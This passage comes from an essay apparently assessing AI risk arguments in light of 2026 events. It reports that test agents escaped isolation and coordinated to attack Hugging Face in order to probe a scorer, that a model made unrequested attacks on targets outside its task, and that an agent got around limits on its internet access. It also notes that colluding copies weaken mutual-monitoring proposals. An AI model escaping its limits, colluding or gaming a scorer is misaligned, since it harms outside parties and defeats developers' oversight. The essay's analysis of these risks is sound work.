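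Thorstad remained sceptical in an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, where he argued for working on present problems such as poverty, disease and authoritarianism. The interview predates these reports. They give him reason to raise his estimate of how much AI can contribute to research, but they don't answer his question about what happens when the easier improvements run out.

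### Whether a safe transition looks likely

In 2023, Bernard saw little evidence that publicly available AI models sought power. By late 2026 there was much more evidence that AI systems could break out of the limits their developers set. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

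METR thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test's scorer worked. Since that isn't an attempt to gain lasting power, the attack supports premise 3, that alignment is hard, more than premise 5, that AI will permanently disempower humanity. It is also relevant to the proposal to have copies of an AI check one another, which works best if their errors are independent. These agents coordinated even though their developers had tried to keep them apart. A carefully designed institution might do better, but it couldn't assume that its copies would fail independently.

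One test gives reason to doubt that alignment will improve automatically as AI becomes more capable. The Next Web reported in September that the British government's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't describe how the released version of Astra behaves.

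Developers have at least shown that they can pause training and hold back a model. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company announced a wider pause for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Detecting such problems and pausing lowers the transition risk, provided developers use the time to fix them.

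It is less clear that they would stop if a competitor didn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Yet in February, Semafor reported, Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and in September Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that month is voluntary and not legally binding.

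All of this evidence concerns the transition to advanced AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI would keep humanity safe afterwards, because nobody has yet seen an advanced system stay aligned for even a decade. Someone who raised their estimate of the transition risk from 10% to 20% because of the incidents of 2026, but kept the chance of later security at 1%, would roughly double the value of cutting that risk by a tenth, from 1.1v to about 2.2v. If they also lowered the chance of security to 0.1%, the same cut would be worth only about 0.4v.
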